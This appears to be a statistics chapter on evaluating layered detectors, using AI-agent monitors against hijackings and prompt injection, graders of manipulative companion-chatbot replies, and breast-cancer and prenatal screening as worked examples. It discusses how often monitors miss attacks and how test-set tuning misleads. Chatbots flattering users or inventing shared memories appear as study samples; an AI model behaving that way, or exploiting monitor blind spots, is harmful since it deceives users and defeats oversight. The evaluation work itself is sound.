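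The main text instead pools the two kinds of attack and uses an exact bound, so 120 catches in 120 sessions give a lower limit of 97.5% on the catch rate. This bound is *one-sided*, meaning it puts the whole 5% chance of error at one end. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end, and its exact lower limit would be 97.0%. One-sided limits suit questions such as how low the catch rate could be, but anyone comparing two studies has to check that both use the same kind of limit.

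A monitor can raise no false alarms in a small test even if its true false positive rate is above zero. This monitor flagged none of the 60 harmless sessions in any category. The contents of those sessions depended on a random seed, and when Ali and colleagues repeated the test with 20 other seeds, 12 of the runs produced one false alarm in 60 for one kind of session. If the other eight produced none, the rate is 12 in 1,200, or 1%. With a true false positive rate of 1%, a test on 60 sessions produces no false alarms 55% of the time.

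For a layer that returns a score, too few harmless cases also make the TPR uncertain. The operator has to choose the score that triggers an alarm, usually by aiming for a certain FPR on harmless cases. Ali and colleagues did this for a classifier of protein sequences, using 362 harmless sequences and an FPR of about 1%, so only four sequences lay above the threshold. One version of the classifier caught 53.9% of the 482 sequences that stood in for toxins, but the 95% interval for that rate ran from 2% to 91% because there were too few harmless sequences to set the threshold precisely.

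### How few cases a conditional catch rate rests on

Of the 34 hijackings that got past the gate, the verifier caught 30. The Wilson interval for this conditional catch rate is 73.4% to 95.3%, almost 22 points wide, compared with 13 points for the combined TPR. The 26 hijackings that the gate flagged don't count toward this estimate.

A better gate makes the estimate of the verifier's catch rate less precise, because it leaves fewer missed attacks to test the verifier on. If the gate had caught 57 of the 60 hijackings, only three would have remained. If the verifier caught all three, the interval would be 43.9% to 100%, and if it caught none, 0% to 56.1%. Both intervals include 50%, so even these results couldn't show whether the verifier catches more or less than half of what the gate misses.

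The number of attacks to prepare is therefore the number of first-layer misses needed, divided by the first layer's miss rate. Estimating a conditional catch rate of about 90% to within 5 points takes roughly 140 misses. This gate misses 57% of attacks, so testers would need about 245 attacks to get that many misses. With a gate that misses 5%, they would need almost 2,800. Testers can save effort by writing attacks they know the first layer misses, but the second layer's catch rate on those may differ from its rate on the misses that occur in real use.

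Yang's larger test gives tighter estimates. The Opus judge caught 68 of the 75 harmful actions that the rule layer missed, with an interval of 82.0% to 95.4%. The Haiku judge caught 30 of the 59 that the Opus judge missed, with an interval of 38.4% to 63.2%. The intervals are far apart and the two groups of misses share only seven actions, so a tester could already have been confident that the rule layer and the Opus judge cover each other's misses better than the two judges do.

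### Comparing the layers with each other

Under the either-layer rule, adding the verifier can't lose any of the gate's catches. The gain over the gate alone is therefore a single proportion, the added catches divided by all attacks, so there is no need to compare the combined rate of 93.3% with the gate's 43.3%. The verifier added 30 catches in 60 attacks, which gives a Wilson interval of 37.7% to 62.3%. An operator who adds the verifier can expect to catch about 38 to 62 more of every 100 hijackings like these.

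To choose between the layers, we can compare the 45 hijackings the verifier caught with the 26 the gate caught, but both were tested on the same 60 cases, so the two rates aren't independent. *McNemar's test* accounts for this by using only the cases on which the layers disagree. The verifier alone caught 30 and the gate alone caught 11. If both layers had the same true TPR, each of these 41 cases would be equally likely to have been caught by either layer, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 11 would have a probability of about 0.004. This is strong evidence that the verifier is better at catching this kind of attack.

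The test doesn't show how much better. The observed difference is (30 − 11)/60, or 31.7 points, and in 1998 the statistician Robert Newcombe published an interval for such paired differences that builds on Wilson's. Its lower end requires two distances: from the verifier's TPR down to the lower end of its own Wilson interval (a, here 12.2 points), and from the gate's TPR up to the upper end of its interval (b, here 12.6 points). The lower end is then

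difference − √(a² − 2·phi·a·b + b²)

With a phi of −0.35, the root is 20.4 points, so the lower end is 11.3 points. The upper end uses the two opposite distances, 9.2 and 11.8 points, and comes to 49.0 points. If phi is positive, Newcombe's preferred version first reduces it slightly. With a phi of zero, the interval would be narrower, from 14.1 to 46.6 points. Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise, because hard cases lower both rates and the effect cancels out in the difference. Here pairing makes the comparison less precise, because the layers tend to miss different cases.

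Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons. Its prior favors positive correlations, with only a 19% chance of a negative one. That is reasonable for two language models answering the same questions, but less so for two layers chosen because they examine different evidence.

The common shortcut of checking whether two layers' separate intervals overlap ignores which attacks each layer caught. In an invented example, a first layer catches 45 of 60 attacks and a second catches 52. Their Wilson intervals, 62.8% to 84.2% and 75.8% to 93.1%, overlap considerably. If the second layer caught the same 45 attacks and 7 more, all the disagreements favor it, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.016. If the second layer alone caught 15 attacks and the first alone caught 8, the p-value is 0.21. The separate intervals are identical in both cases, so the overlap check can't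 distinguish a clear difference from a doubtful one. The check is too strict even for two unrelated samples, because it adds the two margins of error in full when both estimates are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once.

The negative phi is probably not an accident of the sample, though the evidence is weaker than for the difference between the TPRs. If the layers' misses were independent, the probability of a table at least this unusual would be about 0.014 by Fisher's exact test, which takes the row and column totals as given. The Wilson interval for the joint miss rate, 4 of 60, is 2.6% to 15.9%, which includes the independence benchmark of 14.2%. Comparing the two is not a sound test of independence, because the benchmark is itself an estimate from the same 60 cases.

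McNemar's test is also easy to misuse on an added layer. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, studied detectors for software packages that language models invent. Their baseline flags package names that don't exist in the Python registry, and they added a check for packages that exist but have suspicious records, such as a recent registration with no named author. On 1,734 pieces of code, the extended detector raised 10 flags that the baseline didn't, and the baseline raised none that the extended detector didn't, for a p-value of 0.002. But the extended detector reproduced the baseline's flags, so the second count was almost certain to be zero. The 10 flags also came from only two packages, and counting by package gives 2 to 0, for a p-value of 0.5. Hillah and colleagues didn't determine whether either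 package was malicious, so the flags aren't confirmed catches.

### Errors that no interval includes

All these calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the layers will face. The interval for the verifier's conditional catch rate is 73.4% to 95.3% on the developers' own hijackings and 0% to 14.3% on the AgentDojo attacks. Each interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases were drawn from one source, so it doesn't cover how much the rate could change with cases from another source.

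The false alarm rate also depends on the mix of cases. Zhang and Jiang report an overall FPR of 3.3%, with an interval of 1.4% to 7.6%. All five false alarms occurred among the harmless cases about infrastructure, where one overactive rule produced an FPR of 20%. An operator whose agents mostly configure servers could see a rate far above 7.6%.

Wrong labels can also move a result outside its interval. Suppose a second person had checked the Nous labels and judged 4 of the verifier's 30 added catches to be harmless actions. The added catches would fall only slightly, to 26 of 56. But the harmless set would contain 4 false alarms in 34 cases, an FPR of 11.8%, which is above the upper limit of 11.4% calculated from 0 in 30.

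Tuning a layer on the test set makes the interval narrower as well as wrong. If developers revise the layer's rules after each run until it catches all 60 attacks, the Wilson interval will be 94.0% to 100%, however many new attacks the layer would miss. The formula applies only if the rules were final before anyone tried them on the cases.

The formulas treat cases as independent, which overstates the sample size when cases come in related groups. BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which gives a one-sided upper limit of 1.0% on the refusal rate, but Ali and colleagues had generated all the plans from three templates. Counting each template as one case, they calculate a limit of 63.2%.

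## Two AI graders with different errors, and the price of combining them in false alarms

The verifier in Nous added 30 catches on its developers' benchmark without adding a false alarm. Other second layers add far more false alarms. Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A small language model detects behavioural faithfulness gaps*, ran two AI graders on the same 720 chatbot replies, and their figures show how combining the graders affects false alarms.

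The replies come from three chat models (Claude Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) playing a user's companion. Each model answered 120 prompts twice. One answer followed instructions to show a harmful trait, such as flattering the user, making the user dependent or inventing shared memories. The other followed neutral instructions that required honesty.

Each reply has two labels. The *exposure* label records which instructions the model received. The *manifestation* label records whether the reply shows the trait, according to a separate language model with a fixed rubric. The two often differ. Only 221 of the 360 replies written under harmful instructions showed the trait, and so did 4 replies written under neutral instructions. A detector of harmful replies should flag the ones that show the trait, so these 225 are the harmful set and the other 495 are the harmless set.

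The *auditor* is a small language model with 146 million parameters. Its training data paired AI systems' statements with traces of their behavior, such as how a system had ranked its options and why it had rejected some. To apply the auditor to the replies, Shin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to its internal representation of each reply. They fitted the regression on labeled replies from two chat models and tested it on replies from the third. The regression gives each reply a score, and the threshold for a flag is 0.5. The *judge* is a frontier chat model that reads the reply and answers yes or no on whether it shows the trait. It was not trained on these replies. Shin and colleagues describe the auditor as reading a reply's structure and the judge as reading its content.

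Which grader does better depends on the label. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The auditor did better on exposure, with 0.804 against 0.718 for the judge's yes-or-no verdict, but the judge did better on manifestation, with 0.811 against the auditor's 0.690.

### A table that mixes two kinds of error

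The study gives the following counts of right and wrong answers for the manifestation label.

| All 720 replies | Judge right | Judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditor right** | 484 | 39 | 523 |
| **Auditor wrong** | 170 | 27 | 197 |
| **Total** | 654 | 66 | 720 |

Unlike the similar-looking detection quadrants, this table counts a grader as right both when it flags a harmful reply and when it passes a harmless one. The auditor would add 39 catches to the judge's if the 39 replies in the upper right were all harmful ones that the judge missed, but none if they were all harmless ones that the judge flagged.

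The study also reports the TPR and FPR of each grader and of both combination rules, so the count in each quadrant can be calculated. On the harmful set, the judge's TPR of 0.716 corresponds to 161 replies, the auditor's 0.671 to 151, and the both-layers rule's 0.507 to 114. Subtraction gives the other counts. The same calculation with the FPRs gives the counts for the harmless set.

| Reconstructed counts | Both flag | Auditor only | Judge only | Neither flags | Total |
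|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful set** | 114 | 37 | 47 | 27 | 225 |
| **Harmless set** | 0 | 123 | 2 | 370 | 495 |

The sets are small enough that only one whole number fits each published rate. The reconstructed counts also match published figures that the reconstruction didn't use. The auditor recovered 37 of the 64 harmful replies the judge missed, and *precision* (the share of flags that are real) was 0.988 for the judge and 0.551 for the auditor. Adding the two sets together reproduces the original table: 114 + 370 = 484 replies that both got right, 37 + 2 = 39 that only the auditor got right, 47 + 123 = 170 that only the judge got right, and 27 + 0 = 27 that neither did.

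Of the 170 replies that only the judge graded correctly, 123 are harmless ones that the auditor flagged and 47 are harmful ones that it missed. Shin and colleagues apply McNemar's test to the table that mixes harmful and harmless replies and get a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰, which shows that the judge makes fewer errors overall. On the harmful replies alone, the disagreements split 47 to 37 and the p-value is about 0.33, so the test gives no good evidence that the judge catches more of them than the auditor. The judge's clear advantage is in false alarms, where it alone raised 2 and the auditor alone raised 123.

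Shin and colleagues also argue that the graders' errors fall on different replies, so that a panel of both covers more than either alone. It does, but the misses overlap slightly more than independence predicts. If the misses were independent, both graders would miss about 21 of the same harmful replies, but they both miss 27. The auditor catches 37 of the 64 harmful replies that the judge misses (57.8%), compared with 67.1% of all harmful replies (its TPR). Chance could explain the gap, but the pair shows no sign of the negative correlation that made the gate and verifier in Nous work so well together on hijackings.

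### What 37 more catches cost

The judge alone has a TPR of 71.6% and an FPR of 0.4%. The either-layer rule raises the TPR to 88.0% and the FPR to 25.3%. The both-layers rule has an FPR of zero on this test, but its TPR is only 50.7%.

Adding the auditor to the judge therefore produces 37 more catches and 123 more false alarms, or 3.3 *false alarms per added catch*. Adding the judge to the auditor produces 47 more catches and 2 more false alarms. Like the conditional catch rate, this ratio depends on which layer is already in place.

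In medicine, Macaskill, Walter and colleagues propose comparing a single test with a combined one by their *likelihood ratios*, which measure how much a result changes the odds that a case is positive. An alarm from the judge multiplies the odds that a reply is harmful by 177 (its TPR divided by its FPR), while an alarm under the either-layer rule multiplies them by only 3.5. But a pass from both graders divides the odds by 6.2, compared with 3.5 for a pass from the judge alone. When neither option is better on both ratios, as here, Macaskill and colleagues base the decision on the expected numbers of additional true and false positives.

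A higher combined TPR can also disappear if the pair has to stay within a false-alarm budget. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, tested a cheap *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state as it processes an image and a request. Their second layer was a slower pass in which the model reads the same input again with a safety rubric. They chose thresholds on separate data with a 5% limit on false alarms. In one test with the model SmolVLM2, the probe alone caught 34.9% of the unsafe requests at an FPR of 2.4%. The pair caught only 20.6% under the either-layer rule, at an FPR of 3.6%. The likely reason is that two layers sharing one budget need stricter thresholds, and here the second layer was too weak to repay what the probe gave up. (For Shin's judge, too, a lower threshold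 might be a cheaper source of catches than the auditor, since the judge's AUROC for manifestation rises to 0.958 when it returns a confidence score.)

The 37 and the 123 both depend on labels from a single language model. The judge is also a language model reading the same text, so it and the labeling model may miss the same problems. That would make the judge look better and the auditor look worse. If a human reviewer sided with the auditor on 12 of its 123 false alarms, the counts would become 49 catches and 111 false alarms, or 2.3 false alarms per catch. Shin and colleagues call the result provisional until people have checked the labels. Shin, who built the auditor and ran the experiments, has two pending patent applications on small models of this kind.

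The auditor also did worse on Claude Haiku than its average over the three chat models. Claude Haiku produced only 15 of the 225 harmful replies, and the auditor's AUROC for manifestation on its replies was 0.446, slightly worse than guessing. The operator of such a model would have little reason to expect the auditor to catch additional harmful replies, though it could still add false alarms.

### When harmful replies are rare

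In this test, 31% of the replies are harmful, far more than most operators would see in real traffic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They found that 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300, had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 replies is harmful, so a million replies contain 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless ones. The judge flags about 716 of the harmful replies and 4,040 of the harmless ones, so about 15% of its alarms are real. Under the either-layer rule, the pair flags 880 harmful replies and about 252,000 harmless ones, so about 0.35% of its alarms are real.

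With π for the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are harmful, the general formula is

share of alarms that are real = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

The number of false alarms per added catch depends on the base rate as well:

false alarms per added catch = (rise in FPR / rise in TPR) × (1 − π)/π

Adding the auditor raises the false positive rate by 24.8 percentage points and the true positive rate by 16.4, so the first factor, the ratio of these increases, is 1.51. The second factor, the ratio of negatives to positives, is 2.2 for the study's mix of replies and 999 for a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

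| Share of replies that are harmful | Judge's alarms that are real | Either-layer alarms that are real | False alarms per catch the auditor adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% (the study) | 98.8% | 61.3% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 95.2% | 27.9% | 14 |
| 1% | 64.1% | 3.4% | 150 |
| 0.1% | 15.1% | 0.35% | 1,510 |

At the lowest base rate, the auditor is worth adding only if missing a harmful reply is at least 1,510 times as bad as a false alarm. That could be true of a reply that encourages suicide, but it seems implausible for ordinary flattery.

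The base rate can also reverse the ranking of two systems. In *Fusion Under Component Failure (2026)*, a study of detectors for AI-generated images, an ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times that of one of the single detectors. If 1% of images are AI-generated, about 57% of that detector's alarms are correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

When harmful replies are rare, a small uncertainty in the FPR also makes precision very uncertain. The judge raised two false alarms in 495 harmless replies, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.1% to 1.5% for its FPR. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 39% of its alarms would be real at the low end of that interval and about 5% at the high end. The both-layers rule raised no false alarms, so its precision in the study is 1.000. But the upper limit on its FPR is 0.8%, and at that rate only about 6% of its alarms would be real with the same base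 rate.

### A wide screen before a costlier check

In weighing these added false alarms, we have assumed that each one does harm, for example by blocking a good reply. The either-layer rule is easier to justify if an alarm only sends the reply to a slower and more accurate check.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, describe such a screen for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Several of them work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes it. A language model looks for conversations about suicide or self-harm, and clinicians review what it flags. In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found 6 that qualified, and the screen had flagged all of them along with 5 others. Only 6 of the 11 alarms were real, which Stamatis and colleagues accept because the screen is meant to favor catches over precision. (With 6 cases, the exact interval for its TPR still runs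 from 54.1% to 100%.)

A later check can't catch the cases a screen misses, because it never receives them. Sharma and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to screen conversations before a larger model rated them. The small model kept almost 90% of the conversations that showed a moderate or severe problem, and the rest never reached the larger model. If the graders from Shin's study were used as the screen, the whole system's TPR could not exceed 71.6% with the judge alone or 88.0% with the either-layer rule, however good the later check was.

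Suppose the later check confirms 95% of the harmful replies it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. With a million replies and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the either-layer screen followed by this check would find 836 harmful replies and leave about 2,500 false alarms. That is better on both counts than the judge on its own, which finds 716 and leaves about 4,000. Running the check after the judge alone would find 680 harmful replies and leave only about 40 false alarms, so the wide screen is worth using only if the extra 156 catches justify the additional work and false alarms. The assumed 1% may also be too optimistic, since harmless replies that set off a screen could be harder than average for the check to classify.

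The workload depends mostly on the screen's FPR. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge (2026)* calculates the share of cases that a screen forwards as π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR. In its test, a screen for flaws in cloth forwarded 53% of the images, and 85% of those were false alarms, so the two-stage system reduced computation by only 5.1% even though flaws were rare. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the either-layer screen would forward 25.3% of all replies, compared with 0.5% for the judge. Per million replies, the either-layer screen would require about 248,000 more checks and forward 164 more harmful replies. At one cent per check, each additional harmful reply forwarded would cost about $15. At one minute per check, each would take a person about 25 hours.

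*Escalate or Close (2026)*, a study of triage for web attacks, gives a budgeting rule. If a screen forwards a share b of harmless traffic, the later checks cost more in total than the screen once a single check costs more than 1/b screening calls. That threshold is 20 calls for a screen that forwards 5% of harmless traffic and about four for one that forwards a quarter.

A screen can also miss too many harmful cases before it saves much work. *WebOverlay (2026)* tested lightweight screens in front of a detector of pop-ups on web pages. Halving the traffic to the detector meant missing about a third of the pop-ups, while a setting that missed none still forwarded 98.9% of the pages. The study recommends running the detector on every page unless the system is overloaded.

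Someone who wants to save money on the judge might run the cheap auditor on everything and call the judge only for some replies, and the choice of replies determines the combination rule. If the judge checks only what the auditor flags, and a reply counts as harmful only if the judge agrees, this is the both-layers rule. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the judge would run on about 25% of the replies and the system would catch 50.7% of the harmful ones. If the judge checks only what the auditor passes, this is the either-layer rule, which catches 88.0% of the harmful replies but requires running the judge on about 75% of all replies.

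Zhang and colleagues warn against pairing one design's catch rate with the other's compute use, a mistake they found in an earlier implementation. Here, that mistake would make a system appear to catch 88.0% while calling the judge for a quarter of the traffic, but neither design does both. In their measurements, the either-layer design could save little compute because it sent at least 90% of requests on to the slower pass.

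In a third design, a layer that returns a score decides the cases where its score is very high or very low, and a second layer decides the rest. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used this design to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, with a probe as the first layer and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, as the second. The pair missed fewer attacks than the language model alone and used the language model on under 10% of the cases. This works only if the first layer's extreme scores are reliable, and the auditor's AUROC of 0.690 gives little reason to trust its extreme scores.

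### Reporting both rates together

Shin's two graders together catch 88% of harmful replies, up from 72%, but these figures don't cover false alarms. A report on combined layers should give the combined catch rate and false-alarm rate on one line, each with its counts and interval. It should also give both rates for each layer alone, to show how much each layer changes them, and estimate the number of alarms at the deployment's base rate.

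| Rule | TPR on 225 harmful replies | FPR on 495 harmless replies | Alarms per million replies, if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 161, or 71.6% (65.3% to 77.1%) | 2, or 0.4% (0.1% to 1.5%) | 4,750, of which 716 real |
| Auditor alone | 151, or 67.1% (60.7% to 72.9%) | 123, or 24.8% (21.2% to 28.8%) | 249,000, of which 671 real |
| Either-layer rule | 198, or 88.0% (83.1% to 91.6%) | 125, or 25.3% (21.6% to 29.3%) | 253,000, of which 880 real |
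| Change from adding the auditor | +37, or +16.4 points | +123, or +24.8 points | +248,000, of which 164 real |
| Change from adding the judge | +47, or +20.9 points | +2, or +0.4 points | +4,250, of which 209 real |

Readers can use the counts to recalculate the intervals and combine results from several tests. The counts also show which rates, such as the judge's FPR, depend on only a few cases. The Wilson intervals treat the replies as independent, although each reply shares its context with another from the same model.

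The last column can't come from the test set alone, because the test's designers chose its mix of harmful and harmless cases. For this reason, *PreAct-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark for monitors of language models, recalculates precision for a stated base rate. An operator can estimate the base rate by labeling a random sample of real traffic. Of Ash's 600 conversations, 6 qualified, which suggests a rate of 1.0%, with an interval of 0.5% to 2.2%, so the operator should calculate the number of alarms for both ends of that range. Rarer harms need a much larger sample. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, more than half of all samples of 600 will contain no harmful conversations.

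## Two medical tests read together

Shin and colleagues scored their two graders against labels from another language model, so a harmful reply that the labeling model overlooked counted as harmless. Cancer screening has a more independent check. A tumor that every test misses usually keeps growing, so doctors can later see which of the people they cleared turn out to be ill. Medical researchers have evaluated pairs of tests this way for decades. They call the TPR *sensitivity* and often replace the FPR with *specificity*, which is 100% minus the FPR.

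### Mammography with and without ultrasound

Mammography, an X-ray of the breast, is less reliable when the tissue is dense. For the ACRIN 6666 trial, the radiologist Wendie Berg and her colleagues recruited 2,809 women with dense breast tissue and an elevated risk of cancer. Each woman had a mammogram and an ultrasound in random order, and the radiologist who read one didn't know the result of the other. *Combined screening with ultrasound and mammography vs mammography alone* (2008) gives the first-year results for 2,637 of the women. Biopsies and a year of follow-up identified cancer in 40 of them.

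| Women with cancer (40) | Ultrasound suspicious | Ultrasound clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mammogram suspicious** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Mammogram clear** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Each test caught half of the 40 cancers, and ultrasound caught 12 of the 20 that mammography missed. That is a conditional catch rate of 60%, with a Wilson interval of 38.7% to 78.1%. If the misses were independent, the expected number of cancers missed by both tests would be 10, and the actual number was 8. Phi is −0.2, but chance could easily produce a gap this size in 40 cases.

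Flagging every patient with a suspicious result on either test would have caught 32 cancers, but the combined reading caught 31. In the combined reading, a radiologist reviewed both sets of images together whenever either test looked suspicious, then made the final decision. The radiologist presumably dismissed one correct alarm.

Adding ultrasound to mammography increased false alarms. Medical Xpress' *Adding ultrasound to mammography may improve breast cancer detection in high-risk women* (2008) gives false positive rates of 4.4% for mammography, 8.1% for ultrasound and 10.4% for the two combined. Compared with mammography alone, the combination produced about 14 extra false alarms for each extra cancer it detected. If the two tests' false alarms had been independent, the combined rate would have been 12.1%. The actual rate may be lower because the tests tended to flag the same healthy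 women, or because the joint reading dismissed some alarms.

Radiologists recommended 84 biopsies based on mammography alone and 276 based on both tests. The first group included 19 cancers and the second 31, so the proportion of recommendations that were for cancers fell from 22.6% to 11.2%. Of the 192 additional recommendations, one in 16 was for a cancer.

### What later screening found

The trial continued for three annual rounds, in which 2,662 women had 7,473 pairs of examinations. The ASCO Post reports 111 cancers in total. Both tests flagged 26 of them, mammography alone flagged 33, ultrasound alone flagged 32, and both missed 20. Ultrasound therefore caught 32 of the 52 cancers that mammography missed, or 62%, close to the first-year figure. After the first year, the share of women who had a biopsy following the two tests fell from 10.2% to 7.0%, and the share of those biopsies that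 found cancer rose from 11% to 16%.

Nine of the 20 cancers that both tests missed were found only because 612 of the women also had an MRI scan after the third round. Doctors diagnosed 16 cancers in this group, and mammography and ultrasound together had caught 7 of them, or 44%. Across all second-year and third-year screens, the two tests together caught 57 of 75 cancers, or 76%. Without the MRI scans, that figure would have been 57 of 66, or 86%, if none of the nine cancers had surfaced within the year.

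Even a year of follow-up therefore undercounts joint misses. A cancer that either test flags leads to a biopsy within weeks or months, but a cancer that both tests miss is counted only if it is discovered before follow-up ends. The undercount also makes the tests look more complementary than they are. Phi for the first-year table would be zero if both tests had missed 18 cancers instead of 8. Those ten extra cancers among 2,637 women would be 3.8 per 1,000, well below the 14.7 per 1,000 that MRI scans found after both tests had missed them, so the negative phi could easily come from undiscovered cancers.

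The Japanese trial J-START enrolled almost 73,000 women aged 40 to 49 and assigned half to mammography alone and half to mammography plus ultrasound. Because the groups contained different women, the trial has no quadrants, but it shows what changes when a screening program adds ultrasound. *The Impact of Dense Breasts on the Stage of Breast Cancer* reports that sensitivity was 91.1% with ultrasound and 77.0% without it, while specificity was 87.7% with ultrasound and 91.4% without it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that adding ultrasound led to 37 more false recalls and 27 more biopsies per 1,000 women.

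Those sensitivities depend partly on how many of the cancers would never have been noticed without ultrasound. Screening found 184 cancers in the ultrasound group and 117 in the other, a difference of 67. But the ultrasound group had only 17 fewer cancers diagnosed between screens (18 against 35). Many of the other 50 would probably have been diagnosed later, but some might never have made anyone ill. Any cancer of that second kind raises the measured TPR, because it counts as a detection in the ultrasound group but would go uncounted in the other. *Supplemental Breast Ultrasound in Mammography Screening for Women with Critically Dense Breasts* notes that systematic reviews still find too little evidence on later outcomes such as deaths.

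### Dependence among the ill and among the healthy

Two tests can miss the same ill people without raising false alarms about the same healthy people. A single correlation computed over everyone would hide this difference between misses and false alarms. The correlation would also be positive for almost any two useful tests, since both flag ill people more often than healthy ones.

*A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (Hudak, Welton and colleagues, 2026) estimates the two kinds of dependence separately. One of its examples concerns Down syndrome. A fetus with the condition is more likely to have a short thigh bone (femur) or upper arm bone (humerus), and a second-trimester ultrasound scan can measure both. The example combines 11 studies, mostly from the 1990s, and is meant to illustrate the method, not to advise doctors. Only five of the studies published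 all four counts for both affected and unaffected pregnancies. This table adds together the counts from those five.

| Five studies | Both bones short | Femur only | Humerus only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Down syndrome** | 64 | 15 | 6 | 88 | 173 |
| **No Down syndrome** | 89 | 122 | 75 | 2,250 | 2,536 |

The humerus caught just 6 of the 94 cases that the femur missed, or 6.4%. Its TPR across all cases was 70 of 173, or 40.5%, which on its own makes it look more useful as a second test than it is. The false alarms overlap too, since 89 unaffected fetuses had two short bones, compared with about 14 if the false alarms were independent.

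Adding the counts ignores differences between studies, so Hudak and colleagues fitted a model in which each study has its own rates and its own odds ratios. Studies that report the tests only separately help estimate the TPRs and FPRs, but not the dependence between the tests. The estimated odds ratio between the two markers is 61 among affected pregnancies (95% interval 16 to 294) and 22 among unaffected ones (11 to 45). Hudak and colleagues also ran the model with both odds ratios fixed at 1, which assumes independence.

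| | Either-layer rule | Assuming independence | Both-layers rule | Assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 40.7% | 58.2% | 28.3% | 12.3% |
| Specificity | 90.3% | 88.0% | 97.4% | 99.6% |

Under the either-layer rule, independence overstates sensitivity and understates specificity. Under the both-layers rule, it does the reverse. The covariance explains all four errors. The femur's sensitivity is 35.2% and the humerus's is 33.8%, so independent tests would both flag 11.9% of affected pregnancies. They actually both flag 28.3%, a covariance of 16.4 percentage points. The both-layers rule gains those 16.4 points. The either-layer rule loses them, because its TPR is the sum of the two separate TPRs minus the share that both tests flag. It falls from 57.1% to 40.7%. (The model that assumes independence gives 58.2% because it also estimates slightly different separate rates.)

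The same subtraction applies to unaffected pregnancies, where it helps by reducing false positives. The separate FPRs are 7.3% and 5.0%, so independent tests would both flag about 0.4% of unaffected pregnancies. They actually both flag 2.6%, so the covariance is 2.2 points, and the FPR under the either-layer rule falls from 11.9% to 9.7%. Assuming independence therefore overestimates both the sensitivity and the FPR of the combined tests. The error in sensitivity is much larger here, because adding the humerus raises sensitivity by about 5 points over the femur alone, while an independent test would raise it by more than 20.

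Two bones of the same fetus on the same scan are an extreme case. In their other example, Hudak and colleagues paired a score based on signs and symptoms of streptococcal throat infection with a rapid test for the bacterium. The odds ratio among infected patients was 1.45, with an interval of 0.41 to 3.49, and assuming independence raised the sensitivity of the either-layer rule only from 95.6% to 96.8%. The two tests examine different evidence, which may explain the weak dependence, but only two of the eight studies reported full counts.

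### ROC curves

The quadrants describe two tests at fixed thresholds. If a test returns a score, lowering its threshold catches more ill people but also flags more healthy ones. Adding a second test under the either-layer rule has the same two effects. So a second test may catch more ill people without being needed, since the first test with a lower threshold might have caught as many with the same number of false alarms.

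A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots a test's TPR against its FPR at every threshold, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical one. If the threshold is so high that nobody is flagged, the point is in the lower left corner, at 0% and 0%. As the threshold falls, the point moves up and to the right until everybody is flagged, at 100% and 100%. A test that guesses at random follows the straight diagonal between these points. A good test's curve rises steeply at first, because its highest scores belong mostly to ill people. The area under the curve, or AUROC, averages the TPR over all FPRs, so it can favor a test that does well only at FPRs nobody would accept.

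Here is an invented example of a test that scores 100 ill and 1,000 healthy people.

| Threshold (invented) | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 20 | 60% | 2% |
| 80 | 72 | 40 | 72% | 4% |
| 70 | 80 | 70 | 80% | 7% |
| 60 | 86 | 120 | 86% | 12% |

Suppose a clinic uses a threshold of 90 and adds a second test, which catches 15 of the 40 ill people that the first one missed and flags 50 more healthy people. Together, the tests have a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 7%. The first test alone would do better with its threshold lowered to 70, catching 80% of ill people at the same FPR. To beat that at this FPR, the second test would have to catch more than 20 of those 40 people. If it caught 25, the pair would have a TPR of 85%.

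The pair's FPR will often fall between the FPRs of two thresholds. If it were 5.5%, the clinic could compare the pair with a mixture that applies the threshold of 80 to a random half of the people and 70 to the rest. On average, the mixture catches 76% at an FPR of 5.5%, with both figures halfway between the rates for the two thresholds. For a fair comparison, the clinic should also choose the thresholds on one set of people and measure the rates on another.

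### Would a lower threshold have replaced ultrasound?

Two analyses of ACRIN 6666 allow a rough version of this comparison. The radiologists rated each examination on a seven-step scale from "negative" to "highly suggestive of malignancy". The 2008 report counted a rating of "low suspicion" or higher as an alarm. The investigators later reanalyzed the first-year screens with the threshold one step lower, at "probably benign".

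| First-year screens | Cancers caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography, original threshold | 20 of 40 | 4.4% |
| Mammography, lower threshold | 20 of 36 | 10.9% |
| Both tests, original threshold | 31 of 40 | 10.4% |
| Both tests, lower threshold | 34 of 36 | 25.7% |

Lowering the threshold for mammography more than doubled its false positive rate without catching more cancers. Keeping the original threshold and adding ultrasound caught 11 more cancers, at about the same false positive rate as the lower threshold, so lowering the threshold would not have replaced the second test.

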